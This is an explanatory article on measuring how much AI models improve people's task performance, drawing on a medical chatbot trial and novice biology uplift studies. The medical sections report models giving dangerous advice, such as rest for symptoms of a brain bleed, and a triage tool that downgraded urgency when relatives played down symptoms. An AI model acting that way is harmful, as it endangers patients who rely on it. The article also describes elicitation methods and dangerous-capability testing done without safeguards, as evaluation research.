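# How user skill and interface design change the uplift people get from AI models

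## What uplift is and what can change it

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than similar people do without one. The term is used mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Uplift measures the person's performance and reflects the model's ability only indirectly. A model that can answer nearly every question on a virology exam may still help someone very little if they ask it the wrong question, distrust a correct answer, or have no laboratory experience.

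Uplift therefore belongs to a combination of four things:

U(m, u, i, t) = Y₁(m, u, i, t) − Y₀(u, t)

Here m is the model, u the user, t the task and i the interface, meaning the form in which the person uses the model (a chat window, a guided tool, or an agent that carries out many steps with tools such as a browser or files). Y₁ is the outcome with the model and Y₀ the outcome without it. U may change if any of the four changes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who run uplift studies, and they describe a study's result in similar terms, as the effect of one model on one population and one task at one point in time. One interviewee complained that people conflate how well users do with a model today and how well they would do a few years after its release, once they had got better at using it.

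Researchers can't observe Y₁ and Y₀ for the same person at the same moment, so they randomly assign participants to work with or without the model, then subtract the average outcome without it from the average outcome with it. The difference can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, therefore prefers the neutral "treatment effect" to "uplift", which presupposes improvement, though "uplift" remains in common use.

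The term is also often used more loosely. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document that accompanies the model's release), "uplift" is a score from 0 to 4 that experts gave the model after working with it. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Three ratings are weak evidence, but such a wide spread for one model hints that uplift depends a lot on the user, or on what the user tried to do.

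### Why developers and governments measure it

Interest in uplift comes mainly from concern about misuse. Developers worry that a model could help someone without training to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, so they need to know how much help it gives beyond what a library and a search engine provide. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this harmful capability uplift and argues that it measures danger better than tests of whether a model ever produces dangerous text.

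Some of the thresholds that trigger extra protections rest on the same idea. A model crosses Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy such a weapon. This is hard to determine, and Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold. It applied the protections as if it did. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber operations depends more on what a model can do without human guidance, so the user's skill matters less. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without step-by-step human direction.

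Laws also give developers a reason to measure uplift. According to Paskov and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's assessments of cyber and weapons risks to the Californian and European rules. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov's interviewees discussed, six dealt mainly with biology, and seven examined worst-case misuse in some form. The others covered software engineering, medicine and the social sciences, because the same method can also measure benefits.

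### Three scores and two gaps

A full uplift study measures performance on a task under three conditions. Participants in the control arm work without the model, usually with internet access, and those in the treatment arm work with it. Researchers also give the task straight to the model, with no participant involved, to get a model-alone score. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring all three as a minimum, partly because participants in the treatment arm may do well only by passing on the model's output.

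The control arm determines what "without the model" means in a measurement of uplift. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, one group has a frontier model, the other has only web search, and both attempt steps of a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of this kind, warns that search engines now contain AI, so a control arm with ordinary internet access may also get some AI help. Other studies compare a newer model with an older one instead. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, some with Claude Fable 5 and some with the earlier Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of work, a 1.8-fold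 speed-up. This is the uplift of one model over another, and the uplift over having no model remains unknown for this pilot.

Two gaps follow from the three scores:

uplift = treatment arm − control arm

elicitation gap = model-alone score − treatment arm

Elicitation is getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, context, files and tools. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do when someone uses it well and what a given user gets from it. Suppose the control arm of a study scores 20 percent and the treatment arm scores 30. The uplift is 10 points whether the model alone scores 32 or 85. If the model alone scores 32, the participants got nearly everything they could from it, and only a better model would help them. If it scores 85, they got much less from the model than it can do, and training or a better interface might help them get more. Researchers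 can't tell these situations apart without the model-alone score.

The model-alone score is an imperfect measure of what a model can do when used well, because it depends on the skill of the researchers who elicit it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing body, lists their methods: writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute estimates that the possible gain is comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one whose result is an upper limit on the score a model will reach. Researchers have often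 set that limit too low, because, as *The Elicitation Game* notes, users have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. A model-alone score that is too low can therefore make a wide elicitation gap look narrow.

People can also contribute something that the model lacks, which makes the gap negative. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants access to ChatGPT, and training in its use, for data science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve on its own. The consultants beat their control group on three tasks. Such gains are not typical. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, re-examined research in which teams of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, though it describes that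 verdict as too pessimistic. In some trials, people with a model have scored below the model by itself.

### Moderators and mere predictors

A moderator is a feature of the user or the setting that makes the model's effect larger or smaller. Prompting skill, meaning the ability to give a model the right information, ask useful questions and follow up, is a likely moderator. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used such tools, but possibly a good deal for the same person after six months of learning them.

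A simple regression makes the idea exact. Let Y be a participant's score, let T equal 1 in the treatment arm and 0 in the control arm, and let S equal 1 for a skilled user and 0 for an unskilled one:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂S + β₃(T × S) + error

The coefficient β₁ is the uplift for unskilled users, and β₁ + β₃ is the uplift for skilled users. The interaction term, β₃, is the difference between the two, so skill moderates uplift when β₃ is not zero. The coefficient β₂ is how much better skilled users do than unskilled users in the control arm, where no one has the model.

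A feature with a large β₂ and a β₃ of zero predicts success but does not change uplift. A biologist with ten years of lab experience will probably outperform an undergraduate with or without a model, and by the same margin in both arms if the model helps them equally. A study of only people with the model cannot separate the two coefficients, because skilled users' advantage in the treatment arm is β₂ + β₃. If good prompters succeed more often in such a study, they may be getting more from the model, or they might have succeeded more often without it.

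An exercise that Anthropic ran with the Frontier Design Group illustrates the difficulty. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to make a crop resistant to an engineered pathogen. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. The organisers concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which would mean that expertise reduces uplift (a negative β₃). This is plausible, but every team had the model, so the specialists' lead without it can only be guessed. With five teams, even the comparison between specialists and generalists who had the model is rough.

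*Principles and Guidelines* recommends interaction terms such as β₃ over a separate test in each subgroup, because the uplift can be statistically significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in the other when the two effects are almost the same size. A positive β₃ shows that uplift is larger among more skilled participants, but it doesn't prove that more skill would increase uplift, because skilled prompters may also be better educated or more patient. To show that skill causes the difference, researchers have to assign it, for example by training a randomly chosen half of the participants.

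### Three ways to state the size of an effect

When the outcome is success or failure, researchers report the effect on one of three scales. Let p₀ be the success rate in the control arm and p₁ the rate in the treatment arm. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀. The risk ratio is p₁/p₀. The odds ratio is [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)], where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. "Risk" is a term from medicine and here means only the success rate.

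In this invented example, unskilled users succeed 10 percent of the time without the model and 20 percent with it. Skilled users succeed 40 percent of the time without it, and the table gives three possible results for when they use it.

| Group | Control arm | Treatment arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Skilled, result A | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 1.5 |
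| Skilled, result B | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Skilled, result C | 40% | 80% | 40 points | 2.0 | 6.0 |

Under result A, skill does not moderate the risk difference, but it does moderate both ratios. Under result C, it does not moderate the risk ratio but appears to have a very large effect on the other two scales. Under result B, skilled users gain more in percentage points, unskilled users gain more in proportion, and the odds ratios are identical. The regression above gives β₃ = 0.10 for result B. A logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, would give an interaction of exactly zero from the same data because it works on the logarithm of the odds. A report of that trial could accurately say that skill doubles uplift, measured in percentage points, or that skill makes no difference to uplift, measured by the odds ratio.

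Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the main measure because it has no units, which lets readers compare tasks that are scored in different ways. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat that as a sign of a new capability. In a small trial, this can happen by chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5 percent, a control arm of 20 people has a 36 percent chance of containing no successes. The ratio is also limited by the fact that no success rate can exceed 100 percent. Their example of the smallest effect worth worrying about is a ratio of 5, which a group that succeeds more than 20 percent of the time unaided can never reach. For misuse, the risk difference seems the more natural quantity, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of additional successes. A careful report gives both p₀ and p₁ so that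 readers can compute the other measures.

### Four steps from a model to a result

User skill and interface can act at four points between a capable model and a finished task.

First, the user has to get an answer. Developers train models to refuse some requests and run separate classifiers that block others. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Two people may therefore ask the same model the same question and only one get an answer. Refusals also lower test scores, so Anthropic's weapons testers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without those safeguards.

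Next, the user has to give the model the relevant facts, the constraints, and the actual question. In a test, Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model and found that they had to rely on their own subject knowledge to frame queries that got anything useful from it.

The third step is to tell good answers from bad ones. The same testing found scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while those who did not know how carried them forward. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), false details about laboratory equipment badly confused volunteers. Users can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, by rejecting or ignoring an answer that is better than their own.

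Last, the user has to put the answer to use. This takes no effort for an essay, but a laboratory protocol may require hands-on training.

The probabilities for the steps in this example are invented. A user gets an answer 80 percent of the time. In 60 percent of those cases, the user has given the model the information it needed, and the example assumes the model is then always right. The user recognises the good answer in 70 percent of the cases where the model gives one, and carries it out correctly in 50 percent of the cases where they recognise it.

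0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168

A model that is never wrong when properly asked leads to success about 17 percent of the time. If the control arm succeeds 12 percent of the time and people with the model rely on it entirely, the uplift is about 5 percentage points. The uplift would be larger if people went back to their own methods when the model failed them. If they still relied on it entirely, the uplift would be negative if the control arm succeeded more than 17 percent of the time.

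Each step's probability has to be conditional on success at the steps before it. Multiplying separate averages for each step underestimates overall success, because users who do well on one step tend to do well on the others. Suppose a task has four steps, and half of a group passes each step with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. The average at every step is 0.6, so multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁴, or 13 percent. The true success rate is the mean of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, or 33 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the stronger half.

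A trial that records only final success can't show which step is weak, which is one reason the laboratory study recommends measuring success at several points along a protocol. The interface matters because it can take over steps from the user. If the same hypothetical user has an agent that looks up missing information and does most of the execution, and this raises the second and fourth probabilities to 0.9, the user's overall chance of success rises from 17 to 45 percent with no change in the model or the user's skill.

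## How a model's knowledge gets lost in conversation

A trial led from the University of Oxford measured how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should go for help. The three models named a relevant condition almost every time when the researchers asked them directly. Participants who consulted the same models named one about a third of the time, less often than participants who worked without a model.

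### Design of the trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Every scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers merged those lists into an answer key.

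Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a service on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they thought relevant to that choice. The researchers counted the list of conditions as correct if at least one matched the answer key, and they did not penalize wrong ones.

The team recruited participants through an online panel between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to one of four arms. Participants in three of the arms each chatted with one model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control arm could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses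 per arm. The researchers also gave each model the scenarios and both questions directly, 60 times per scenario, to get the model-alone score.

### Naming the condition and choosing what to do

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, an elicitation gap of about 60 percentage points. All three groups that used a model also did significantly worse than the control group, so the uplift was negative.

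Bean and colleagues found that the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control arm as among the models' users (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), or an odds ratio of 0.57 for treatment over control. The loss in percentage points depends slightly on the exact success rates. If the models' users succeeded 34.5 percent of the time, the control arm succeeded about 48 percent of the time, and if they succeeded 30 percent of the time, the control arm succeeded 43 percent of the time. Either way, the uplift was about −13 or −14 points. People in the control arm were also 1.57 times more likely to name one of the more serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

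The models were much weaker at choosing a course of action. Alone, GPT-4o agreed with the doctors in 64.7 percent of cases, Command R+ in 55.5 percent and Llama 3 in 48.8 percent. A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. Participants with a model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, so the elicitation gap was at least 20 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11 for Command R+. The gap for Llama 3 was about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

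None of the treatment arms differed significantly from the control arm on this question. Across all four arms, 43.0 percent of choices were correct, and people in every arm tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. A comparison between two arms of 600 responses each has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used chatbots were worse at naming conditions than the control arm, but there was no clear difference in deciding where to go for help, which matters more to a sick person. The team's short summary concludes that people are better off not using chatbots, which is right only for naming conditions. Participants may not have noticed either result, since those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control arm to recommend language models to friends and family for medical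 questions.

### Where the correct answers went missing

The researchers also checked which conditions the models mentioned in the conversations. This gives a third score, between the model's score alone and the participants' final score, and shows where correct answers were lost. In some cases the model never named the correct condition, and in others it did but the participant left it out of the final answer.

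| Model | Model alone | Named in the conversation | In the final answer | Lost before the model named it | Lost after the model named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 29.0 points | over 31.2 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 32.2 points | over 32.5 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 17.6 points | over 38.7 points |

The 34.5 percent figure is an upper limit for all three groups, so the last column shows the smallest possible loss. The shares in the third column have margins of error of about 6 points, so Command R+'s lead there is uncertain.

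The same loss can be written as a chain of proportions. For GPT-4o, the conversation preserved 69 percent of the model-alone score, and participants then kept at most 53 percent of what was left:

0.947 × 0.694 × 0.525 = 0.345

The two proportions are 68 percent and at most 51 percent for Llama 3, and 81 percent and at most 47 percent for Command R+. Participants probably kept an even smaller share of the good suggestions, because some will have named the right condition without the model's help.

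These proportions also give a rough idea of what would have helped. Suppose participants had described every case fully, so that the models named a relevant condition as often as they did alone, but participants still kept the same share of good suggestions. At most 43 to 51 percent of final answers would have been right, depending on the model. That is roughly the control arm's rate, so fuller descriptions alone would probably have done little more than cancel the harm. If the conversations had gone exactly as they did but participants had recognised every relevant condition the model named, between 66 and 73 percent of final answers would have been right, far above the control arm.

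Participants had good reason to find the choice difficult, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0 percent of these were correct. Participants' final lists contained 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

Part of this loss comes from the scoring. Because wrong conditions were not penalized, a participant who copied down everything the model mentioned would have scored between 66 and 73 percent. Most people gave one or two conditions they believed in, which is sensible but scores worse under this rule. The rule may also inflate the models' scores, since a long list has more chances of a match. It does not easily explain why the control arm did better, because that arm answered the same question under the same rule.

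### Inside the conversations

To find out how the information got lost, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. They recorded whether the participant gave enough information at the start or later on, whether the model's suggestions were accurate, and whether the participant followed them.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked and some unprompted. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the diagnosis. The participant had a written description of the case, and typing it out in full would have given the model nearly the same input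 as the researchers did.

Participants left out information largely because they didn't know what the model needed, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. A doctor deals with this by asking questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the models' failure to ask to their training, which teaches them to continue the text in front of them but not to notice what is missing. A model given half a description therefore tends to answer based on that half. Some developers build tools that ask the user for the missing facts.

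Several participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. Such a question can lead the model to discuss stress even if the symptoms suggest another cause.

The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two conversations, a model focused on a term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

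In the most alarming example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. These are symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. GPT-4o told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues note that only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly, a medically important detail which partly justifies the different answers. But the same symptoms can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the advice to rest was dangerous even though the first participant hadn't mentioned a sudden onset. Each participant saw only their own answer, so they had no way to know that a slightly different message would have changed it.

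Some participants corrected the model. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, one participant steered it back to the correct conclusion. Others judged the answers in ways that had little to do with medicine. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld some information, then used it to check the model's suggestions.

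Thirty conversations show that these failures happen, but they are too few to estimate precisely how common each one is. The true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 70 percent. The sample supports one part of the calculation above. If roughly three in ten participants never filled in the missing details, a loss of 18 to 32 points before the model names the condition is about what one would expect. The models' misreadings also account for some of that loss.

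### Why exam questions did not predict the result

Developers usually support claims about a model's medical ability with scores on exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested whether such scores would have predicted how well people did when using the models. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, choosing those that mentioned conditions from their scenarios. They then compared each model's score on those questions with its users' results on the matching scenario.

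On the exam questions, the models typically scored above 60 percent, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Their scores were higher than their users' results in all 30 combinations of model and scenario when the task was naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 when it was choosing a course of action. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent while its users scored below 20 percent. The exam scores also had little relation to which scenarios users found hard.

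This last finding is weaker than the others because some scenarios had very few matching questions, such as six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage. With six questions, a single answer moves the score by 17 percentage points, and noise of that size can hide a real relationship.

The gap is large because exams test the knowledge a model already has and leave out the two steps at which users in the Oxford trial lost it. Whoever writes an exam question has already done the patient's work of choosing the relevant facts, stating them precisely and leaving out most of the rest. The question also lists possible answers, and nobody has to understand the model's reply or decide whether to believe it.

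### Simulated users as a substitute for people

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a second language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues also tried this. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and asked it to consult one of the three models in plain language without inventing symptoms. They ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

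The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 percent of the time, both well above what real people achieved with the same models. The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time, so the simulation still lost some of their knowledge, but about half as much as the real conversations did.

Simulated patients also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none of them. Their scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios real people would find difficult. The researchers fitted lines to predict real people's scores on each scenario from simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that real people scored 10 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33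 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error were as large as 0.51, so a modest relationship could still exist.

The likely reasons are that a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its context, doesn't forget or skim, and writes in much the same way every time. It also has the underlying model's medical knowledge, and an instruction to act like a layperson probably doesn't remove all of that, so it will tend to mention the symptoms that matter.

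The same problems occur outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on a standard set of 165 tasks for AI agents. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, and the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers overstated the agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so a fixed adjustment is unlikely to correct the error. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

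Better instructions help only somewhat. In *The Average Patient* (2026), researchers had models answer a nine-question mental health questionnaire as if they were patients, then measured how much the answers differed from one another. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.23 when it played patients from a one-line description, compared with 8.09 for real people with the same total scores on the questionnaire. Reminding the model that people differ raised its score to 2.49, and adding a biography lowered it to 1.95. Showing it five answer sheets from real people helped much more, but raised the score only to 4.51.

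*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for tests with real users, which it treats as the gold standard. Both views can be right, depending on the purpose. A simulator that is too polite to every assistant may still rank them correctly, which is enough for a developer choosing between two versions. But measuring uplift requires knowing how often people actually succeed, and the Oxford simulation overestimated that by a wide margin.

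Newer simulations try to copy the way real patients hold back information. The medical part of *PersonaChatBench* (2026) keeps the facts of each of 200 cases fixed and varies the simulated patient's trust, patience, concern for privacy and willingness to volunteer information. The model in the doctor's role learns a fact only when the patient discloses it. This is the right thing to test, because an assistant that never asks will miss things. Only a comparison with real patients can show whether the simulated ones leave out the same facts.

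### Newer models and real patients

The Oxford trial's statistics are sound enough for its main result. Most participants gave two responses, but the tests treat all 600 responses in an arm as independent, which makes the confidence intervals somewhat too narrow. Even if a person's two responses were perfectly correlated, the interval around the odds ratio of 1.76 would widen only to about 1.3 to 2.3. The researchers replaced 98 participants because models failed to respond, and another 101 left partway through, but the dropout rate did not differ significantly between arms.

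The age of the models is a more serious limit. All three date from 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people would get better results with them. More medical knowledge could hardly have helped participants name conditions, because the models working alone were already right 94.9 percent of the time. If the losses in conversation stayed in proportion, a perfect model would have raised participants' results by less than 2 percentage points. To help more, a newer model would have to be better at conversation, asking for missing details and making clear which of its suggestions is most likely. Newer models may well do both, but higher exam scores are not evidence that they do.

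The models themselves had room to improve at recommending a course of action, and a more recent product still made serious errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, with no patients involved. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies, although it handled classic ones such as stroke correctly. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when friends or family played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Two users with the same illness may therefore get different advice if one mentions that relatives think it's nothing.

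The participants' situation was artificial too. They were not ill, the researchers paid them £2.25, and they worked from a page of text. Real patients have more reason to make an effort and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But they don't start with a clear written description of their symptoms, and they may be frightened or in pain. It is hard to say which differences matter more. The scenarios also covered common conditions that many people would recognise, and Bean and colleagues caution that results might differ for rarer ones.

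Evidence from people with real symptoms supports at least part of the Oxford account, that models don't get all the information they need from users. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to different versions of a Google model. Versions that interviewed the user diagnosed more accurately than one that let the user lead. But the study scored the model's list of diagnoses and did not test what users concluded from it, so it doesn't show whether they would have recognised the right answer. It also had no control arm without a model.

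A larger trial in China comes closer to repeating the Oxford design with newer models. According to its record on the clinical-trial site Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology planned to recruit 6,360 laypeople and finished collecting data in July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 short cases and, without help, gave a diagnosis and a level of care. They then consulted either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The first answer shows what each person knew beforehand, which the Oxford trial did not measure. The team also gave the same cases to the models alone and to 33 doctors.

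The record lists no results, and one of its rules could affect any future ones. The researchers exclude people in the search arm who finish in under 180 seconds and people with a model who finish in under 360. Conversations take longer than searches, so some difference is reasonable. But if the higher limit removes more careless participants from the DeepSeek arm than the lower one removes from the search arm, the model will look more helpful than it was.

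## Why novices with a model can score below the model alone

In the Oxford trial, each person used one model for a short online task, and most of the model's relevant knowledge never reached the final answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave participants several leading models at once and up to 13 hours for the longest task. These participants did far better with the models than without them, but on some tests they still scored well below the models alone.

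Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations, or at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They chose biology tasks that matter to legitimate scientists but could also help someone cause harm. All of the work took place on computers. They defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and relied on participants to describe their own backgrounds.

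### Two cohorts and eight benchmarks

The first cohort had ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they worked through six benchmarks (standard test sets) of written and multiple-choice questions. Each person alternated between working with and without the models, so the researchers could compare the same person's results under both conditions. The second cohort had 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds who could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one arm, and most did a single long task.

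| Benchmark | What it tests | Time limit | Tasks | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical knowledge of work with pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Common laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | Reading papers, data and protocols | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |
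| World Class Biology | Research questions with up to five parts | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |
| ABC-Bench | Biology problems that require coding | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in six parts | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |

People in the control arm could search the web but had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries in Google's results. People in the treatment arm had a tool that connected them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. Every 30 minutes, participants in both arms wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

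The first six benchmarks in the table depend on the same ten people, who each gave roughly 40 answers or more. One person with unusually good or bad habits could therefore shift the results of all six.

### Four times the odds

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. These figures don't fit together if 4.16 is a ratio of success rates, because 4.16 times 5 percent is 20.8 percent. They do fit if it is an odds ratio, which is how the paper labels the interval:

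odds in the control arm = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

odds in the treatment arm = 0.0526 × 4.16 = 0.219

success rate in the treatment arm = 0.219 / 1.219 = 0.18

The risk ratio follows from the odds ratio and the control arm's success rate:

RR = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) = 4.16 / (0.95 + 0.208) = 3.6

Novices with models were correct about 3.6 times as often as the control group, with a confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The risk difference is about 13 percentage points. Converting the odds ratio to a risk ratio changes the estimate only modestly because success was rare in the control group, and the two ratios are close when both success rates are low.

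The overall figures are also lower than one would expect from the individual benchmarks. The treatment arm scored above 25 percent on every benchmark for which Zhang and colleagues give a numerical score, yet their overall estimate for it is only a little over 17 percent. This is probably because the overall estimate comes from a statistical model and describes a typical person on a typical question. When success rates are low and vary a lot between questions, that estimate falls below the plain average.

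Which benchmark shows the larger improvement depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. On the VCT, accuracy rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent, a gain of 23 points and a ratio of 5.4. On the HPCT, it rose from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, a larger gain in points (31) but a smaller ratio (4.0).

The models did not help on Long-Form Virology, the longest task. Participants with models scored 53.4 percent and those without scored 58.2 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think this is because they gave everyone the key research paper at the start, so participants had to understand it but not find it. According to Scale AI's own summary of the study, the gaps between the groups were largest on longer, more complex tasks, but this task was an exception.

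These results all come from knowledge and reasoning tasks done on a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, contrasts them with the small effects found in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a wet-lab trial from the same month in which participants also needed manual skill.

### Scores with and without a participant

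The researchers also collected model-alone scores, and on four benchmarks they tested experts, who could use the internet but not a language model. The table below lists the scores they reported as numbers. A dash marks a score they only plotted on a chart or did not collect.

| Benchmark | Control arm | Treatment arm | Experts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
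| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average of models) |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that both groups took. The comparison favors the novices because they had 90 minutes per question, compared with 15 to 30 for the experts.

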